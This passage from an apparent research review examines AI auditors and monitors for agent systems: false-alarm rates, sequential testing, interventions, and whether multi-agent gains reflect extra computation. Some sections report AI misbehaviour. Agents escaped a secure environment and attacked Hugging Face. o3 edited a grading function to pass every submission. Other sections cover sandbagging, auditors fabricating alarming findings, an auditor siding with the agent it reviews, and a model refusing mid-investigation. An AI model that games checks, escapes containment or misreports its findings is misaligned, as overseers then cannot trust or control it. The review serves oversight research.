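An auditor can also hold back a dangerous reply before the user reads it. Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops*, using 900 medical prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. DeepSeek R1 or Med-PaLM wrote an answer, and two other models, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, scored it for ethical violations (0 to 9) and risk (1 to 5). If either score was above 2, the first model revised its answer from a list of changes, for up to five rounds. The team calls the loop deterministic, although every model ran at a temperature of 0.7.

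The violation score fell by 89% for DeepSeek R1 and 85% for Med-PaLM. But the two models that graded the final answers had also triggered the revisions. The loop stopped when they accepted an answer, so low final scores were almost guaranteed, much as the Duke clinical supervisor's zero violation rate reflected its own rules. No clinician checked whether the answers had become safer.

The risk scale may have penalised good advice. It gives the highest risk level to any answer that addresses a life-threatening emergency, so correct first-aid instructions would fail. The generator could pass by giving vaguer answers, and the team didn't measure whether the revised answers were still useful.

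Joshi and Rudow (2026), in *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, used a more independent grader, the labels from a public benchmark that people had helped to label. Their system reviews chatbot replies about self-harm. A first agent labels each reply as safe, unsafe or uncertain, and passes doubtful cases to agents that examine risk or legal compliance. Cases that remain doubtful go to a person. All the agents ran on GPT-5, as did the single agent they were compared with. The test used 112 replies, and at least one benchmark label was wrong because it marked a message about a suicide hotline as unsafe.

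| Average per run of 112 replies | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| Sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe replies labelled safe | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Safe replies labelled unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the study not counting replies sent to a person as correct. If a person had labelled all of those correctly, the single agent would have made about 15 errors per run and the multi-agent system about 12. The multi-agent system also let through slightly more unsafe replies, the more dangerous kind of error, though the numbers are too small to establish a real difference. A hospital with staff to read 17 doubtful replies might reasonably prefer the single agent.

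## How many false alarms does an auditor raise, and do its objections lead to repairs?

When an auditor looks for something rare, most of its objections can be wrong even if it seldom flags safe work. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are unsafe, and the auditor catches 90% of the unsafe actions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would correctly flag 90 actions and wrongly flag 495, so about 85% of its objections would be false alarms.

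| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Safe (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

The auditor raises 585 flags and 90 of them are right, or about 15%. In general, if *u* is the share of actions that are unsafe, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{ud}{ud + (1-u)f}$$

Better detection would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the auditor caught all 100 unsafe actions, that share would be only 17%. Cutting the false rejection rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 65%.

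Real auditors may do worse than assumed. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) first assumed that a judge would catch 90% of failed runs and wrongly flag 2% of sound ones. Dubey then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on 161 prompts and measured rates of 55% and 5%. At those rates, if 1% of runs failed, only about one in ten of the judge's flags would be right.

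### AI auditors reading agents' logs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents had escaped a supposedly secure internal environment. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to do most of the reading. METR warned that these models might have made errors that nobody caught. It also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much as Arslan's auditor followed the agents' reports.

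Because of these doubts, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models as auditors. It used MALT, a collection of agent logs in which METR's human reviewers had labelled two kinds of misbehaviour. The first is reward hacking, or cheating to get a better score. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to write a program for a contest problem but instead edited the grading function so that every submission passed. The second is sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. METR typically produced the sandbagging cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from the model's written reasoning, so they may not resemble sandbagging that a model starts on its own.

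At a false rejection rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the flags were correct. By the formula above, a 5% false rejection rate produces that ratio when 3–4% of logs contain misbehaviour. If misbehaviour were rarer, a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

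Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't good enough where someone must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for false alarms even though nobody knows which flags are false. If *F* is the share of all actions that the auditor flags, then

$$u = \frac{F - f}{d - f}$$

In the opening example, *F* is 5.85%, which gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%. But the correction needs an accurate value for *f*. A team that believed the false rejection rate was 5.5% would estimate that only 0.4% of actions were unsafe.

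Labelling a log is also easier than working out what happened in an incident. *how good are slop vestigators* describes a benchmark that scores AI investigators mainly on how many of the important findings they cover. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, but in most of its runs it refused to continue partway through and an older model took over.

Training can make false alarms more common. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. They first rewarded an auditor for findings that looked concerning, or for correctly identifying a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and made half of the training targets harmless.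 The resulting auditor scored above 99% at avoiding false positives. A shop that rates its refund auditor by the number of problems it reports would encourage false alarms in the same way as the first rewards.

### Errors planted in economics papers

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested auditors in *Verifying the Verifiers* because their project had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, far too many for people to check. They listed the types of error such papers can contain and measured how many errors of those types each of 80 verifier set-ups found.

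The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of a verifier that finds half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% detection rate doesn't measure how many of the verifier's other findings were wrong. The team studied precision, the share of findings that are valid, by having an expert judge the findings of a different model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best detection rate when the team chose it. Because the two results come from different models, they don't show that one model both finds nearly every error and raises few false alarms.

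The 99% also comes from papers with one planted error each. Detection fell when a paper contained several errors, as most bad papers probably do. The testers planted only types of error they had thought of, so the test can't show how a verifier handles other types. As in Song's experiment, unintentional errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the verifiers' confidence scores too unreliable to justify having people read only the papers the verifier was unsure about.

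### Auditing a run while it happens

An auditor that checks every step of a run can stop an error from spreading, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm than one that gives a single verdict on the finished run. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, a 20-step run with no errors has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to audit teams of agents as they work. After each step, the model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. The researchers trained it on pairs of sound and failed runs, and in each failed run they marked the earliest step where a correction could have led to success. Some failures occurred naturally, and the researchers created others by inserting an error into a sound run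 and letting the agents continue.

On held-out runs, AgentForesight raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training. The two were closer on failed runs, where AgentForesight identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.0%. The training therefore seems to have reduced false alarms more than it improved the detection of faulty steps.

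In one failed run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich instead of the correct answer, Bolton, and the managing agent passed the mistake on. AgentForesight attributed the error to the search agent. Gemini 3 Flash attributed it to an earlier planning step by the managing agent, and DeepSeek raised no alarm.

AgentForesight also did better than the other models on Who&When, a collection of runs from other agent systems. That collection contains only failures, so it can't show whether the false alarm rate stays low on unfamiliar systems. Even a prompt alarm may leave little time to act, since 61% of the 771 failed runs that Dubey examined from Zhang and colleagues' data ended within three steps of the error. The main experiments with AgentForesight stop at the alarm, so they don't test whether it leads to a better result.

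### Keeping false alarms low over a long run

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit false alarms over a whole run with sequential hypothesis testing, a set of statistical methods for evidence that arrives piece by piece. E-valuator takes the scores that any verifier gives to an agent's steps and keeps a running ratio:

$$M_t = \frac{\text{probability of the scores up to step } t \text{ in a run that will fail}}{\text{probability of the same scores in a run that will succeed}}$$

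Suppose the refund auditor rates each step as good or doubtful. It rates 60% of steps doubtful in failing runs and 20% in successful runs, and for simplicity the ratings are independent. The likelihood ratio of failure to success starts at 1. Each doubtful rating multiplies it by 3 (0.6 / 0.2), and each good rating halves it (0.4 / 0.8). Three doubtful ratings in a row raise the ratio to 27, while one doubtful rating followed by two good ones leaves it at 0.75.

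In successful runs the ratio's average stays at 1, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. At most one successful run in 20 can ever reach a ratio of 20, because a larger share would push the average above 1. If the shop raises an alarm at 20, it will therefore wrongly stop at most 5% of successful runs, however many steps they have. This result is called Ville's inequality.

Nobody knows the exact probabilities for a real agent, so E-valuator estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. It then sets the alarm threshold using the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, the formula requires at least 116 of these successful runs to guarantee a 5% limit and 765 for a 1% limit. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

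E-valuator was tested on question answering and mathematics. The test on HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts, allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%.

| Method on HotpotQA | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own scores | 84% | 60% |
| Scores with a threshold set from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit on false alarms and still caught most failures, but few businesses would accept stopping 31% of good runs. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early cut the text the agent generated by 16% but lowered its accuracy from 57% to 49%.

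The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the past ones. Dubey's monitor also learns its threshold from past runs. When Dubey moved it from an agent using Qwen to one using Llama without resetting it, it flagged 75% of sound runs. A limit on the false rejection rate also doesn't cap the share of flags that are wrong. The auditor in the opening example meets a 5% limit, yet 85% of its flags are false alarms.

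### When a correct warning makes things worse

A correct alarm helps only if the agent responds to it usefully, and the system will also interrupt some runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Intervention Paradox*, using a small critic model trained to predict whether a run would fail. The critic was accurate. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the first as more likely to fail with probability 0.94.

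When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again (rollback), or let the action stand and warned the agent that failure was likely. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

The team tried both methods with and without calibration, which adjusts the predictions so that about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of failure do fail. They calibrated by dividing the critic's scores by a fitted constant, called a temperature. For the agent running on Qwen-3-8B, calibration cut the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates from 24.5 to 13.6 percentage points, but it made little difference for MiniMax-M2.1.

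| Tasks | Agent's model | Success without intervention | Success across the four kinds of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated housework) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
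| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No intervention beat leaving the agent alone on HotpotQA or GAIA, even with calibration. On ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed, the largest gain was 2.8 points.

A simple formula explains the pattern. Let *e* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *h* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

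$$\Delta = er - (1-e)h$$

Interventions help on balance only when *e*, the share of runs that would fail without them, is greater than *h* / (*r* + *h*), where *r* is the chance that an intervention rescues a failing run and *h* is the chance that it ruins a good one. Interventions were 7.3 times as likely to ruin a good MiniMax run as to rescue a failing one, so they would help MiniMax only if more than 88% of its runs were failing anyway.

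Most of the harm was due to the timing of interventions. On HotpotQA, all of it came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent was about to answer correctly. A rollback at that point often made the agent abandon its answer and start searching, which triggered further interventions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening during the first two steps.

With Qwen on HotpotQA, rollbacks guided by the critic gave a success rate of 51%, while rolling back equally often at random moments gave 49%. More accurate predictions of failure would have helped only a little, since intervening only in the runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

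These interventions gave the agent little information, though, because the critic predicted failure without identifying a mistake. The team also tried longer explanations, which raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model wrote these explanations, so the results don't test how an agent responds to an auditor that has found evidence of a specific error.

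Vasudev and colleagues suggest running about 50 tasks with and without an intervention before deploying it. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, the intervention rescued 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones. At those rates, it would help if more than 82% of runs failed without it, and 89% did. The full test showed a gain. But at an 11% success rate, 50 tasks include only five or six successes in each pass, so a pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of how many successful runs an intervention ruins.

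### Objections that do lead to repairs

Dubey got much better results by using program code to check for specific mistakes. The agents in this test gathered figures with tools and reported a total. One check recalculated the total from the tool results, and another tested whether the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failed runs and flagged none of the 63 correct ones. A statistical monitor for unusual behaviour caught 54% of failed runs and flagged 17% of correct ones.

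After an objection, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue. Dubey compared several messages on 55 failed runs, repeating each test three times.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|
| No message, only another attempt | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
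| The finding, including the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Only the message naming the failed check clearly beat a plain retry after Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons. The messages with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, but the agents repaired no more runs with them. The differences between the better messages are too small to tell which is best from 55 runs.

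Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. The checks never flagged a correct run, so the repairs ruined none, and *h* in the formula above was zero.

The checks also raised no false alarms in a later set of 120 runs, where they caught 93% of failures. Across both sets, they rejected none of the 127 correct runs, though the true rate of false alarms could still be about 3%. The repair test appears to have used the first set, which Dubey had studied while writing the checks, so it may somewhat overstate the gain from repairs. The agents used small models on tasks that were unusually easy to check, because code can work out the correct total.

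Some failures also can't be fixed by a retry. In 25 runs with five kinds of planted fault, retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and none of the others. If a tool is broken, a retry returns the same broken result. Ending a run early still saved steps, because an agent stuck in a loop stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Retry, roll back, abstain or ask a person

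The controller has to choose how to respond before anyone knows whether the auditor's objection is right, so the harm from a false alarm matters as much as the chance of a repair.

| Response | Suits | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A mistake the generator can correct | Possible damage to correct work |
| Roll back | A mistake at a known step, with effects the system can undo | Correct steps lost |
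| Abstain | Work where a wrong result is much worse than none | Correct work withheld |
| Hand to a person | A case that needs missing facts or authority | The reviewer's time and attention |

A retry works for a refund draft with a miscalculated total. The objection should name the failed check. The controller also needs to limit the number of attempts, because even the terminal agents that could test their own work repaired only about half of the errors their first checks exposed. Rollback works for a wrong change to a customer's file if the system saved the earlier version, but it doesn't work for a completed payment.

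Abstaining makes sense when the agent can't get the information it needs, such as an order record that no longer exists. But it only prevents errors and doesn't correct them. A high abstention rate can also make a system look safe when it isn't very useful, as with the clinical supervisor that withheld most of one model's answers.

Human review works only if there are few enough cases to read carefully. If each of the 585 flags in the opening example took five minutes, reviewing them would take 49 hours, including 41 hours on false alarms. A second automatic check could reduce the load. If it kept 90% of the real problems and removed 90% of the false alarms, the reviewer would receive about 130 cases, 81 of them real. This assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first auditor's, but they are often related.

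The shop could also let the auditor decide the easy cases and send the rest to a person. Ni (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, calculated what share of agent runs a judge could grade alone with at most 10% of its decisions wrong. A small, specially trained judge could grade 30–59% of the runs, depending on the type of task. The calculation has to account for repeated attempts at the same task, because a judge that misgrades one attempt may misgrade them all. A standard method that ignored this could approve the judge for 98% of runs and still exceed the 10% limit in 17.5% of simulated repeats.

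People can also find problems that the auditor's verdict misses. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that engaged in sabotage, and the automated auditor alone exposed only one. Catching the other two required evidence from a person who read some of the transcripts the auditor had scored as most concerning.

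## Does the gain come from the separate agent or from extra computation?

Suppose the refund shop adds an auditor, and the number of wrong refunds paid falls from 30 in 100 to 12. The drop may have little to do with the auditor being a separate agent. The new system makes at least two model calls per refund instead of one, its instructions include a checklist, and the auditor may open an order record that the refund agent never looked at. A single agent with the same number of calls, the same checklist and the same record might have improved just as much.

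*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined whether extra computation explains the gains in nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single model that answered once. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine its answers, usually by a vote.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, had five agents debate their answers. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%. But a majority vote among the five agents' opening answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. From unrounded figures, the debate's gain splits into two parts:

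$$\underbrace{4.5}_{\text{debate over one answer}} = \underbrace{7.6}_{\text{having five answers}} - \underbrace{3.1}_{\text{discussing them}}$$

A debate is not an audit, since no agent in it can reject the result, but the same subtraction works for an auditor.

Computation budgets rarely match exactly, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for comparing a team of agents with a baseline when their budgets differ. A win for the team counts only if the baseline used at least as much computation. If the team fails to beat a baseline that used the same amount or less, the extra agents added nothing on that task. Any other result is inconclusive.

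### One model in every role

Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, prove that under certain conditions a team built from one model behaves exactly like that model working alone. At each step *t*, the controller picks a role $i_t$, and the model *b* writes a message based on that role's instructions *p* and the history *h* so far:

$$m_t \sim b(\cdot \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1})$$

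This expression does not depend on whether the message comes from a second agent. If a single conversation switches to the auditor's instructions at the same point, with the same history, the model gives each possible next word the same probability as it would in a separate auditor agent. The histories therefore match at the next step and at every later step of the task.

The proof assumes that tools return the same result for the same input, and that the controller chooses the next role using only the visible history and tool results. It also assumes that both versions pick words by the same fixed rule or with the same random draws. Under these assumptions, an auditor that runs on the refund agent's model and reads its whole conversation is the refund agent with new instructions.

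Many auditors fall outside the proof. A single continuous conversation can't reproduce the history of an auditor that reads only the draft and the order record, because the conversation already contains the generator's reasoning. This difference can matter a great deal, as Arslan found by deleting one clause from the agents' reports. An auditor that runs on a different model also falls outside the proof, because it replaces *b*.

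A gate also breaks the assumption that every step is a call to the same model, but this matters less because a single agent can run the same program as a tool. If the controller enforces the result, the gate works equally well, and the gain comes from the program and its enforcement. Hidden tests are an exception because they lose their value once the generator can read them.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-4o mini on workflows from two automatic design methods, AFlow and their own OneFlow. They ran each workflow as a team of agents and then as one agent that changed roles. The table gives scores out of 100.

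| Benchmark | One direct answer | AFlow, team | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
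| DROP (reading) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

The teams raised the average score from about 73 to 79. A single agent achieved nearly all of that gain, averaging 78 with AFlow and 79 with OneFlow, so most of the improvement came from the sequence of steps rather than from using separate agents.

The experiment doesn't match the proof exactly, because the single agent kept the whole conversation while the team's agents worked from shorter extracts. In a test with Qwen-3 8B, the single agent running AFlow read 3,269 tokens per problem instead of 2,302, and its HumanEval score rose from 86.8% to 90.5%. The longer history may explain both this gain and the 3.7-point drop in the AFlow score on HotpotQA.

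Using one agent also cut the estimated cost of the six benchmarks by 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow, assuming the provider caches the conversation perfectly. When the team ran Qwen on its own hardware, the time per problem hardly changed.

In a pilot, a mixed team of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never beat the best single-model workflow by more than 0.4 points. The pilot used one automatic design method, and Xu and colleagues stress that their single agent can't substitute for a well-designed mixed team. They also didn't separately test the effect of adding a reviewer that can reject work.

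### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A second theoretical argument goes further and suggests that a single agent should usually do better. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that agents write their messages from what they have read. Let *C* be everything a single agent can read, *M* the messages that a team's agents pass on, and *Y* the right answer. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

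$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing on a summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so a perfect reader of *C* does at least as well as a perfect reader of *M*.

Real models miss information in long or cluttered documents, so a short, well-chosen message may be more useful than the full text. The inequality also doesn't cover an auditor that queries a database the generator didn't use, because the database adds information from outside *C*.

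Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts, giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across eight pairings of model and dataset, and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. The design most like an audit, in which a judge picks one of several workers' answers, averaged 31.0%, perhaps because each worker had a fraction of the 500 tokens. At 100 tokens, the debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the models produced almost no useful reasoning. They also found that limits set through Gemini's interface didn't reliably control how many thinking tokens the model used.

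Agents that use tools have more ways to benefit from dividing the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same prompts and tools for every design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
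- **Centralised:** an orchestrator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator runs the team, but the agents can also talk to one another directly.

| Share of tasks completed | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
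| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three moves, but the centralised team used up its budget by assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

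The financial result is the strongest in favour of teams, but it provides little evidence about auditing. The independent team completed 55% of the tasks without any checking. So at most 8 points of the centralised team's 28-point gain could have come from the orchestrator's checks, and some of those 8 probably came from better planning.

The budgets may not have been fully equal. Kim and colleagues report the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens for every design. But the centralised team took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, and had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens at nearly the same success rate, so it must have used about three times as many tokens in total. This makes the teams' failures more convincing, since they failed despite the larger budget, and their success in finance less convincing, since the extra tokens could explain it.

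Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of tasks. This is consistent with how auditing works, since a better generator leaves fewer errors to catch. But the estimate comes from only six benchmarks, two of them with 20 tasks per combination. Kim and colleagues describe the link between the number of agents and single-agent success as an unconfirmed tendency.

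### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The same study reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. These figures aren't counts of wrong answers, so they don't show that central checking prevents three-quarters of them.

Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The trace-level factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Both 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors.

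A 17-fold increase in failures would be impossible here anyway. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks in the study's summary, so even a team that failed every time would have a task-level factor of only 1 / 0.534, or 1.9. From the reported success rates, the actual factors are

$$\frac{1-0.370}{1-0.466} = 1.18 \quad\text{(independent)} \qquad \frac{1-0.463}{1-0.466} = 1.01 \quad\text{(centralised)}$$

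The independent team, whose agents worked unchecked, failed about 18% more often than the single agent. Coordination in the centralised team lowered the failure rate, but only to about the single agent's level.

### Six team designs against one agent

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, rebuilt six well-known multi-agent systems with the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and scoring. They compared these systems with a single agent on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, running everything three times. They also ran each system once on GAIA, a set of 165 harder tasks that involve searching the web and reading files.

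| System | Correct, ten benchmarks | Tokens per task | Correct, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 35.8% |

Each run of the underlying agent had a step limit, but a system could run that agent as often as its design required, so total computation varied widely. ChatEval and LLM-Debate did worse than the single agent on the ten benchmarks despite using more tokens, which is clear evidence against them on this mix of tasks. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen also did worse, but they used at most half as many tokens and might improve with more.

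EvoAgent won all three runs, but it used 27% more tokens and searched for better prompts, so its gain has at least three possible causes. About 65 of the roughly 100 extra tasks it solved came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, scored 85.3% on following detailed writing instructions, against 63.1% for the single agent, but only 4.4% against 48.9% on competition mathematics. It did worse partly because discussion turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In 371 school mathematics problems from one run, the first agent was right but the final answer was wrong in 36 cases, while the reverse happened in only 6.

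Two other results make Jarvis's lead on GAIA less important. Every team did worse than the single agent when Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4.1. When Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, which created agents as needed, this setup solved 66.7% of the tasks with about a sixth of Jarvis's tokens. Claude Code had different tools and limits, so the surrounding software may matter more than the number of agents.

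### Three results that favour teams

Some studies report much larger gains. In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025), a team of agents gave usable advice on a computer outage in 100% of trials, compared with 1.7% for a single agent. But 116 of the study's 348 trials simulated a person working without AI, and all 348 used the same outage, in which a faulty update had broken a login service and the remedy was to return to version 2.3.0.

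Both systems ran on TinyLlama, a very small model. The single agent had to diagnose the fault, propose a remedy and assess its risks in one call. The multi-agent team used one call for each job and passed the results along. None of its agents could reject another's work, so the study doesn't test an auditor.

The two systems also had different information. Of the prompts that Drammeh prints, only the team's risk prompt names version 2.3.0 as the last stable one. That matters because a program scored the advice by looking for version numbers and commands, and by counting the words it shared with a model answer containing "v2.3.0":

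$$\text{quality} = 0.4 \times \text{validity} + 0.3 \times \text{specificity} + 0.3 \times \text{correctness}$$

Every output got full marks for validity, so each started at 0.4 and needed just over 0.5 to count as usable. The single agent averaged 0.403 and the team 0.692.

The team's score was the same in all 116 trials, which Drammeh presents as deterministic quality. But the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its texts may have differed, and a scorer that checks for a few patterns can give different texts the same mark. If the texts were identical, the 116 trials provide little more evidence than one. The study still suggests that a very small model gives more specific advice when it handles one job at a time. Testing whether this requires separate agents would mean giving a single agent the same facts and the same three prompts in one conversation.

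The evidence from stroke treatment is much stronger because it covers about 1,900 patient cases and six main models. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their framework cut the share of cases with invented information from 33.6% to 20.6%. Treatment accuracy also rose for every model, for example from 68.5% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

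However, the framework has no auditor. One "agent" summarises the case, another supplies four reasoning steps drawn from clinical guidelines, and a third limits the answer to four options. The baseline model had none of this help and answered once in free text, which an automated grader had to interpret.

Yan and colleagues measured how much each part added to treatment accuracy. The reasoning steps added 6.3 percentage points, the fixed options 3.8 and the summary 0.6. A single prompt could contain both the steps and the options, so only the summary clearly needs another call. Its small benefit may come partly from the model that wrote it, DeepSeek-R1, which is larger than most of those tested. The study is good evidence for giving a model guidelines and a fixed set of choices. It didn't measure how much each part reduced invented information, and a more tightly structured answer may leave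 less room for invention.

In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested a chain of reviewers, but they deliberately made the first agent unreliable. It ran at a temperature of 1.0, with instructions to answer confidently, give specific details even when extrapolating, and avoid disclaimers. Two reviewers then corrected its answers, using the same model, Llama 3.1, at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05. Over 310 prompts, the chain's hallucination score improved by 31–36%, depending on how the researchers weighted the score's parts.

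| Measure (0 to 1) | First agent | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims presented as fact | 0.477 | 0.436 | 0.488 |
| References to evidence | 0.303 | 0.310 | 0.273 |
| Disclaimers | 0.135 | 0.208 | 0.184 |
| Framing as uncertain or unreal | 0.348 | 0.510 | 0.551 |
| Visible reasoning and labels | 0.146 | 0.395 | 0.086 |

The score subtracts the last four measures from the first, so an answer's score can improve when caveats are added, even if every false claim remains. This is roughly what happened. With equal weights, the whole improvement came from disclaimers and uncertain framing, while the other three measures got slightly worse. The final answers contained slightly more unverified material than the first agent's.

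The experiment shows that reviewers can restore caveats that the first agent was told to omit. It didn't include a comparison with an ordinary single agent, such as Llama 3.1 at a temperature of 0.1 with instructions to be careful, which might have scored as well with one call. Llama 3.1 also graded most of the measures, and nobody checked whether the answers were true.

### How to run a decisive test

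A decisive test would give the single agent everything the audited system has except the separate auditor. The refund shop could use about 1,200 past requests for which staff have already determined the right outcome. Its agent would draft each refund once, and every condition would start from those drafts.

| Condition | After the first draft | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
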